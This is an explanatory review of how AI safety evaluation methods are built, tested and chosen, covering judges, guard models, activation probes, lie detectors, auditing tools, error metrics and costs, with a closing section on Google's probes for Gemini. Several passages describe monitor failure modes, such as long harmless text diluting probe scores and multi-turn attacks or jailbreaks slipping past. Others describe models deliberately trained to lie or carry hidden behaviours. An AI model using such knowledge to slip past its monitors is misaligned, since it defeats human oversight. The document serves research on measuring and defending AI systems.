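# Choosing and tuning AI safety evaluation methods, and the risk of overfitting to benchmarks

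## Safety evaluation methods and how they are themselves tested

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in harmful or unintended ways. It may test whether a chatbot explains how to build a weapon, treats one group of people worse than another, or has a goal that its developers never intended. Such tests soon produce more text than people can read. For a single Chinese-language test, Yang, Huang and colleagues collected 37,660 answers from four language models (*Who Judges the Judges?*, 2026). Evaluators therefore leave most verdicts to an instrument, usually other software, called an evaluation method. The AI system it examines is called the target system. Evaluation methods make mistakes, and every safety claim based on a method inherits its mistakes, so researchers test the methods too.

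### Kinds of evaluation method

The review *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides evaluation techniques into behavioural ones, which examine a model's outputs, and internal ones, which examine the computation inside it.

The judge, one of the behavioural methods, is a language model that reads a response, usually along with the original request and written instructions, and returns a verdict. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude judged whether the target system declined each request and whether it gave usable harmful content. A guard model such as Llama Guard reads the same kind of text and returns a label like "safe" or "unsafe", but it is a classifier that its developers trained for this one task. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes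 the popularity of judges to their flexibility, since an evaluator can change the standard by rewriting the instructions.

A probe takes in activations, the numbers the target system computes internally as it processes text, and returns a score. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise when text requests or assists a cyberattack. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 501 billion in the model it monitors, and gives a new score after every token, or word fragment.

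A lie detector takes a model's statement and further evidence about the model, and returns a score for whether the model believes the statement is false. The term covers several mechanisms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors: a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, a classifier that uses the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, and two probes.

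All of these methods require the evaluator to name the fault in advance. Auditing tools are for cases where nobody knows the fault. An auditing tool takes in a whole target system and returns clues, such as a batch of responses whose opening words the investigator chose. The investigator then uses the clues to guess the fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent, a language model that acts over many steps, as the investigator. The agent questions the target system with the help of a tool, then submits ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A judge checks whether any of them is right.

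A bias audit estimates how unequally a system treats different groups of people, based on its responses to inputs that concern them. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten such audits on ten leading models. Eight detected bias with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Two widely cited audits were no longer informative, because current models answer their direct questions neutrally.

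### Benchmarks for systems and benchmarks for methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), the idea is that if every system faces the same conditions, differences in the results must come from the systems. Most safety benchmarks score AI systems, but a method benchmark scores evaluation methods by checking their verdicts on test cases against known answers.

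The same dataset can be used to evaluate chat models and to test the classifiers that judge their answers. Yang and colleagues attached reference labels to 37,660 answers. By those labels, 11 percent of the answers from Qwen3.5 and 28 percent of those from Kimi-K2.5 were unsafe. The same labels were also used to score seven automated safety classifiers. On answers to adversarially disguised questions, the best classifier caught 64 percent of the unsafe answers, while the guard model WildGuard caught 23 percent. Such misses can make chat models look safer than they are. By the reference labels, about 20 percent of the answers to the disguised questions were unsafe, but WildGuard flagged only about 7 percent, including false alarms.

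A test case can be a whole model rather than a piece of text. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models, then scored auditing tools on those models.

### Where the known answers come from

Human annotators are the obvious source of labels for testing a safety evaluation method, but they disagree. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators gave the same initial label to 85.5 percent of 27,819 items. Agreement is worse on hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 between annotators (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect) on borderline prompts drawn from the errors of a strong guard model. Hard cases also separate good methods from middling ones, so human labels are weakest where they matter most for benchmarking methods. Some of the disagreement is about policy, which facts can't settle. *Safety-Flag*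 (2026), which draws on seven earlier benchmarks to test content moderators, keeps each benchmark's own labels because the seven use different notions of unsafe content.

Many "known answers" now come from language models. Yang and colleagues had three models label every answer, sent the disagreements to a fourth, and had experts check samples ranging from 20 percent of the unanimous cases to 80 percent of those where all three models differed. They left 465 answers marked "disputed" and excluded them from the error rates. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A score against such labels measures agreement with the labelling models, and the method being tested may make the same mistakes.

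Researchers can also test a method on a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way, so that they know what the method ought to find. But this training leaves marks that a naturally flawed model might lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that the training had shifted their activations even on unrelated web text, in a way that revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with access to these shifts was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect.

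In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found a different kind of damage in a sample of 80 published organisms. Chat quality had dropped to 86 percent of the original model's level, and a measure of how natural the written reasoning looked had dropped to 47 percent. When they retrained the same organisms with a gentler technique, one interpretability tool's performance improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. A method's score on a model organism therefore depends partly on how the organism was made.

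Worse, the model organism may lack the flaw altogether. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that they believed their supposed lies were false.

Synthetic cases are invented scenarios, often with a prompt that pushes an ordinary model into misbehaving. They are easy to make in quantity, but the model may take them for fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a prompt that casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents, with the President asking about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its own posture and gaze, as in a short story. The benchmark that contains this prompt would label the reply dishonest, although the model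 may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers still need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

### Error rates

Suppose that a method examines 100 responses, of which 20 are harmful, and either flags or passes each one. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
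| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A method tested on 20 harmful and 80 harmless cases might flag 16 of the harmful ones and 8 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful cases it misses, is 4 of 20, or 20 percent. Its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, is 80 percent. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 8 of 80, or 10 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 16 of 24, or 67 percent. Precision falls when harmful cases become rarer, even if the false negative and false positive rates stay the same.

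Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 88 percent here. It can be misleadingly high when one kind of case dominates. A method that never flagged anything would still reach 80 percent on this table. Yang and colleagues measured WildGuard's accuracy at 82 percent, but its recall at 23 percent. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of case. In the table, that is the mean of 80 and 90 percent, or 85 percent, while the method that never flags anything gets 50 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 73 percent here.

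Many methods give each case a score, and the evaluator chooses a threshold above which cases are flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs; if the harmful case had the higher score in 1,440 of them, with no ties, the AUROC would be 0.90. Random scoring gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it does not measure how many harmful cases a method will miss at the threshold eventually chosen.

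### Access and data

Evaluation methods differ in how much access to the target system they need. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also includes internals such as activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as a scale that starts with the output alone, then adds the raw scores or probabilities behind it, and then adds the hidden layers one at a time, from last to first. Judges and guard models can work from the output alone, while probes need the hidden layers. Lie detectors and auditing tools exist in both black-box and white-box versions.

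Building a method also takes labelled cases, which researchers divide into three sets. They fit the method on the training set. They use the development set, which many papers call the validation set, to compare versions, choose settings and fix the threshold. They keep the held-out test set for the final measurement. Alfano and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their probe so that it flagged at most 5 percent of the harmless conversations in their validation data. The probe then flagged 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in the test data.

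The data used to tune a method and the data used to test it should not share anything the method could memorise. Cooney and colleagues tuned their lie detectors on 3,000 samples and evaluated them on about 5,000 others, with different trivia questions and different instructions to lie or be honest. Had they split the samples at random, the same instruction could have appeared in both sets. This kind of separation is harder when there are few cases. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, but their reported results include behaviours from that group, so their success rates are partly based on cases used in development. Even results from an untouched test set apply only to cases like those in the set, which is the problem of distribution shift.

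### One name, several measures

The definitions above are standard, but published figures with the same names often measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and records how each defines its metrics. Accuracy is always the number correct divided by the total, but a correct response may be the right moderation label, a correct short factual answer, or obedience to an explicit rule. F1 may be calculated over whole prompts sorted into safety categories, or over single claims in a text, judged by whether a source supports them. A "safety score" can mean that the model never leaked a forbidden piece of information, or it can be a weighted average of medical criteria. Refusal rates are the most misleading, because some benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and others penalise refusing harmless ones, so a high rate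 can be good or bad depending on the benchmark. Solanke did not systematically count how often these differences occur, so the examples show that the problem exists across several families of metric, but not what share of comparisons it affects.

Even with the same dataset and guard model, results can change substantially depending on how evaluators count ambiguous verdicts. Qwen3Guard can label an answer "disputed" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". When Yang and colleagues counted disputed verdicts as safe, it caught 45 percent of unsafe answers with a false positive rate of 7 percent. Counting them as unsafe raised the detection rate to 60 percent and the false positive rate to 15 percent. These false positive rates cover only safe answers to risky questions. The dataset contains no ordinary requests, so the rates cannot be used to predict how often the guard model would interrupt ordinary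 users.

Most of these measures also ignore how bad a failure is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, and that only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. On a pass/fail count, a method that misses four mildly rude replies scores the same as one that misses four working recipes for a poison.

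Someone choosing an evaluation method from published scores like these has to decide which method suits the job, given the accuracy it demands, the access available and the price. They also have to judge how far to trust a score achieved after the method's developers tuned it, and whether the top method on the benchmark will still be the best on a different system or task.

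## How much accuracy a given use requires

Choosing an evaluation method is an instance of the problem that Rice (1975) described in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. The problem has four parts: the cases to be handled, the candidate algorithms, a measure of performance, and a rule that picks an algorithm for each case based on its features. In safety evaluation, the cases might be a mix of short chatbot replies and long transcripts of AI agents at work. The candidates might be a guard model and a judge, and the rule might send the replies to the guard model and the transcripts to the judge.

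The best method depends on the performance measure, and the right measure depends on how the evaluator will use the verdicts. If one method raises fewer false alarms and another misses fewer harmful cases, which is more accurate depends on how much each type of error matters. The importance of each error differs between screening a model's traffic, estimating how often the model misbehaves, and comparing it with another model.

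### Screening every output

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Method A flags 1 percent of the harmless requests and misses 10 percent of the harmful ones. Method B flags 0.1 percent of the harmless requests but misses 20 percent of the harmful ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 89.95% |
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 80 |
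| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, A clearly outperforms B. In real traffic, A's ten extra catches come with about 9,000 extra false alarms, so B is the better choice unless one miss is as bad as about 900 false alarms. Ordinary accuracy isn't useful for choosing between them, because a method that never flagged anything would score 99.99 percent, higher than either.

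This problem also arises in computer security. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting break-ins, because they are so rare compared with ordinary activity.

The comparison is even more lopsided if the company's reviewers can read only 1,000 flagged requests. Reading in random order, they would find about 9 harmful requests among A's flags and about 74 among B's. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two situations. The evaluator should add up the harm the errors cause when each decision stands alone, but count how many of the top-ranked cases are harmful when a fixed budget limits how many cases anyone can act on.

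The figure of 900 depends on how common harmful requests are. In general, the break-even value of a miss, counted in false alarms, is

(harmless share × difference in false positive rates) / (harmful share × difference in miss rates).

For A and B, the break-even value is (0.9999 × 0.009) / (0.0001 × 0.1), or about 900. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, it would be about 9. One product may therefore need different methods for different kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues report that self-harm has a prevalence of 0.05 percent and sexual content 5.93 percent in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If A and B had the same error rates on both topics, A would be the better choice for self-harm only if a miss were worse than about 180 false alarms. For sexual content, the break-even value would be 1.4.

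Balanced accuracy also implicitly sets how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Because it weights the two error rates equally, one miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms when there are 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. Some evaluators might accept that ratio for a request about biological weapons, but few would for a rude joke.

### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

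An evaluator who wants only the overall rate of misbehaviour doesn't need every verdict to be right, because errors in the total can be corrected. The method's flags come from two sources, the bad outputs it catches and the good outputs it flags by mistake. Writing FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate,

observed rate = true rate × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true rate) × FPR.

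Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

If a judge with a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent flags 140 of 1,000 outputs, the corrected rate of bad outputs is (0.14 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or 12 percent. About 120 outputs were bad, and the judge correctly flagged 96 of them and wrongly flagged 44 good ones.

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + FNR) and too low when the true rate is above it. This crossover point is 20 percent for the judge above. It is much lower for a method with few false alarms and many misses, which is why WildGuard made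 the chat models in the Chinese-language test look safer than they were.

The correction fails in several circumstances, including when the judge is poor. The denominator, 1 − FPR − FNR (Youden's J), is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. Any error in the numerator is divided by J, so a J of 0.1 makes it ten times larger.

The rate of a rare behaviour is hard to estimate even with a good judge. In the screening example, Method A flags 1.009 percent of requests when the true rate is 0.01 percent. The formula gives the correct rate if the false positive rate is exactly 1 percent. If it is really 1.1 percent and the evaluator still enters 1 percent, the corrected rate is 0.12 percent, twelve times too high. If it is really 0.9 percent, the corrected rate is negative. Testing A on 1,000 harmless requests would leave a standard error of about 0.3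 percentage points on its false positive rate, which is far too large for this correction.

Lee and colleagues compute a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the sample of outputs. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Across six models, the 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Their analysis also shows that when a behaviour is rare, extra human labels narrow the interval most if most of them go to harmless cases, because the false positive rate is the largest source of uncertainty.

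Since the correction needs human labels, the evaluator could instead use those labels to estimate the rate directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues derived how accurate a judge must be to be worth using, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a large number of human labels. If the judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15 percent when half of all outputs are bad, which is the most favourable case, and below about 4 percent when 5 percent of outputs are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. So a judge good enough to measure a common fault may be worse than a modest sample of human labels for measuring a rare one.

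The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. It still works if the share of bad outputs changes. But if the new outputs are harder to judge, the correction uses the wrong error rates, and the observed rate can't be used to detect the problem.

### Comparing two models

An evaluator comparing two models may hope to skip the correction, since the same judge examined both. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show when this works. If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, then

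observed difference = (1 − FPR − FNR) × true difference.

A judge with 2 percent false positives and 10 percent misses would shrink a true difference of 3 points to 2.64 points, but on average it would keep the models in the right order. A judge with a higher J (1 minus both error rates) preserves more of the difference. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by it. In 75 percent of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked five models, compared with 68 percent for accuracy and 62 percent for F1.

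The simulated models misbehaved in 1 to 50 percent of cases. The advice is less reliable for much rarer behaviour, because false alarms add random noise as well as shrinking the measured difference between models. Method A has the higher J, but at the screening example's rate of 1 in 10,000 it would need about seven times as many outputs as Method B to detect the same small difference between two models.

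The assumption of equal errors is a bigger problem. Suppose that two models both misbehave 5 percent of the time and the judge misses 10 percent of the bad outputs from each. On good outputs, however, its false positive rate is 2 percent for the first model and 6 percent for the second, perhaps because the second likes to discuss dangers at length. The observed rates are then

- first model: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4 percent
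- second model: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.2 percent.

The second model looks more than 50 percent worse than the first, though the two are equally safe. A larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain. Correcting both models' results with the error rates measured on the first doesn't help either, because it gives 5 percent and 9.3 percent, a wider gap than before.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which such a comparison ranked two models in the wrong order. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased that deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38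 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample of each model's output, then adjusts that share using the judge's verdicts on the rest. PPI++ gives those verdicts little weight when the judge is poor, so it doesn't divide by a tiny J. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value.

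The warning signs seen in biology can be absent in other subjects. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied. The judge's J was moderate for both, and the difference between the two values could have been due to chance. The raw verdicts still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. When these look bad, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for an estimator that gives a better answer.

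When a judge is used to compare two models, consistency can matter more than a low error rate. Given enough data, a mediocre judge that errs at similar rates on both models will usually rank them correctly, while a more accurate judge that scores one of them more harshly may not.

### Monitors for landing aircraft

Engineers who work on other safety-critical systems have faced the same choice of measure. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a vision system that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. A monitor checks each image and can reject it, so that the aircraft does not rely on the system's answer. They scored monitors on three measures adapted from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*:

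- Safety gain is the share of all images on which the vision system was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the system was wrong and the monitor let the image through.
- Availability cost is the share on which the system was right and the monitor rejected the image anyway.

Unlike the usual error rates, all three measures have the total number of images as their denominator, so they account for how often the vision system fails and describe what would happen in use. They also make false alarms hard to overlook. In the screening example, Method A would have a residual hazard of 10 per million images and an availability cost of about 10,000 per million, compared with 20 and 1,000 for Method B.

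The vision system was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues tried three monitors: one checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range, one looked for unusual images, and one looked for unusual activity inside the vision model.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
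| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Unusual model activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

On their own, the three monitors were almost equally good at catching errors, but the one that used the model's internals rejected less than half as many good images as either of the others. Using all three together roughly halved the hazard but needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues judged this loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

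Even these measures need to be interpreted together. On images with heavy artificial noise, the monitor for unusual images reduced the residual hazard to zero, with a safety gain of 81.6 percent and an availability cost of 18.4 percent. The two percentages add up to 100 because the monitor rejected every image. The availability cost was low only because the vision system was rarely right.

### When nobody knows what an error costs

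The landing study reports hazard and availability separately and leaves readers to weigh one against the other. Anyone choosing a method must do this, but an obvious objection to doing it with numbers is that nobody knows how many false alarms are as bad as one missed bomb recipe. People disagree about it, and the same filter may serve products with very different risks.

The problem with this objection is that a measure without an explicit weight still has an implicit one. Flores and colleagues point out that ranking classifiers by accuracy means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers.

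Their alternative is to evaluate classifiers over the range of weights that informed people consider plausible. They demonstrate it on predictions of breast cancer risk, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended thresholds for treatment range from a risk of 1.66 percent to 3 percent. Treating at 3 percent implies that missing a case is about 32 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, and treating at 1.66 percent implies that it is about 59 times as bad. One of their four models, adjusted for a threshold of 2 percent, had the worst average score across all possible thresholds but the best between 1.66 and 3 percent.

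The same approach works for the two screening methods. The table gives the total harm from errors on the million requests, measured in equivalent false alarms.

| One miss is worth | No screening | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 1,000 | 10,100 | 1,200 |
| 100 false alarms | 10,000 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| 900 false alarms | 90,000 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| 5,000 false alarms | 500,000 | 60,000 | 101,000 |

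People whose estimates of how many false alarms are as bad as one miss range from 20 to 800 can all choose B without agreeing on a number. If their estimates range from 100 to 5,000, the table doesn't settle the choice, but it shows that the choice depends on whether a miss is worse than 900 false alarms.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to choose the range, and for catastrophic harms there may be no agreed upper limit. Flores and colleagues average over the range, which requires scores that users can treat as probabilities, but many judges return only a label. A single weight also treats every miss alike, although one missed request may be an insult and another a plan for an attack. Evaluators can make a separate table for each kind of harm to address this. They should also vary the assumed share of harmful requests, which is often as uncertain as the relative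 harm of misses and false alarms. If only 10 of the million requests were harmful, a miss would have to be about 9,000 times as bad as a false alarm before A became the better choice.

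## Access to the system and the price of a method

The company choosing between Methods A and B could run either one. In practice, an evaluator may be unable to use the most suitable method, because it needs information that the target system's developer keeps private or because it costs too much to build or run.

### What each level of access allows

Judges and guard models need only a system's responses, which anyone with a chat interface can collect. Other methods need more.

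| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface or API | Responses | Prompting, judges, guard models |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model considers each possible next token | Lie detectors that compare the probabilities of different answers |
| Activations | The model's internal numbers as it processes text | Probes |
| Weights | The model itself | All of the above, plus fine-tuning (further training) |

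A developer can also offer fine-tuning as a service without handing over the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts this as "grey-box" access, along with limited access to probabilities and activations. The term is not standard. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a system's logs, prompts and records of tool use, but nothing from inside the model. An auditor could train a probe on activations but not on logs, so an access agreement should list the data it covers instead of relying on the label.

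Outside evaluators often get only black-box access through an API, at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, describes a trade-off between access and independence, in which auditors with no ties to a company are freest to criticise it but often can't see enough of the system to investigate deeply. *Expanding External Access* warns that query limits, even on a chat interface, can leave an evaluator with too few responses for a statistically meaningful result, and that the safety filters around a released model can hide its capabilities.

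### Building, running, labelling and waiting

Building an evaluation method takes data, computing and staff time, and running it costs money for each case. Testing it requires human labels, and training it often does too. The evaluator may need new labels for each new target system. A method can also make users wait, as when a judge must approve a request before the chatbot answers.

Which method is cheapest depends on how often the evaluator will use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, a probe costs $20,000 to build and almost nothing to run, while a judge costs $500 to set up and $0.002 per response. The probe becomes cheaper after about 10 million responses. A company with a popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but an auditor with 10,000 responses to check would pay only $520 for the judge.

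When the target system is an AI agent, producing the behaviour to be judged can itself be expensive. *SecProbe* (2026), a test of coding agents on security flaws, puts the model cost of generating 353 tasks at about $226. Running nine models once on every task under each of two agent programs would cost about $5,000, or roughly $0.80 per attempt. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, estimates $50 to $500 for about 1,000 runs of each agent, and $1,500 for seven agents. These estimates look low, since the token counts and prices it lists give a total of about $2,400.

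Capability tests have similar costs. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running a recent model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, costs several hundred dollars, and that one run through a version with images can cost over $2,200. Developers may repeat such runs dozens of times. Someone tuning a judge can avoid most of this expense by saving the agents' transcripts and testing every version of the judge on them.

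More expensive judges are usually more accurate, but not always accurate enough. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into the work of AI research agents and checked whether judges scored the damaged version below the original. More expensive judging setups generally did better, but when judges scored each whole run or report separately, the best result was 54.5 percent, on errors in tool use. Judging an agent's full run was also less cost-effective than judging its final report, because the run is longer and its errors are harder to find.

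A specialised tool isn't necessarily good value either. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared commercial and open-source misuse detectors with general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 flagged every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had a false positive rate of 1.5 percent. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, two small specialised detectors, flagged none of these requests. Many of the specialised tools responded more to the form of known attacks than to the meaning of a request. Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the private systems that AI companies use on their own products.

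### Probes for Gemini

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which uses probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because a request to attack a website can closely resemble a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming.

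A second language model could check every prompt, but one as capable as Gemini might double the cost of the service. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed to answer the prompt. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The saving depends on having those activations, and an auditor with only saved text would first have to run Gemini on it again to get them.

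The main problem in designing a probe is how to turn a score for every token into one score for the whole prompt. The simplest design, the mean linear probe, takes an average:

score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns in training. Averaging the token scores works poorly when a short attack is surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts with a mean above zero. An attack of 20 tokens in a prompt of 100 gives a mean of 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same attack gives a mean of −0.99, and the probe misses it.

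An attention probe learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight:

score = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

In this formula, yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to the activations, vⱼ is the token's score, and q is a learned list of numbers that determines the weights aⱼ, which add up to 1. The full probe adds together several such scores, each with its own q and its own way of computing vⱼ. The design can still fail on very long prompts. If each of the 20 attack tokens had a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token, they would have over 99 percent of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only about 2 percent in a prompt of 900,000.

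Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a rolling window. Their probe computes the weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with both sums running from j = t − 9 to t

Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute the attack. But a long prompt contains many windows, and a single suspicious-looking one is enough to cause a false alarm.

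### Tests that differ from the training data

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short, and deliberately tested them on different material. None of the ordinary prompts in the development set involved programming, while those in the test set were all programming requests. Other test sets contained conversations that turned malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The long harmless prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long attacks by inserting harmful requests into similar material.

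They combined the test sets' error rates into a weighted average, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Ordinary prompts have the highest weight because real attacks are rare. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted average on the development set.

The table gives the weighted error and some of the separate error rates. The "selected probe" is the rolling-window design chosen for further experiments.

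| Method | Weighted error | False alarms, long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
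| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |

The published totals match the separate error rates if a missed attack has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the weighted error would be about 3.1 percent for Flash, 4.2 percent for the selected probe and 12.3 percent for the mean linear probe. These three stay in the same order, but the selected probe falls slightly further behind Flash.

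The rolling window solved most of the problem with long prompts. The plain attention probe missed 88 percent of long attacks and the selected probe missed 3 percent, though neither was trained on long prompts. The selected probe was better than Flash at catching jailbreaks but missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks. No method was best on every test set. One probe, which added up the highest token scores in the prompt, caught every long attack but flagged 44 percent of the harmless long prompts.

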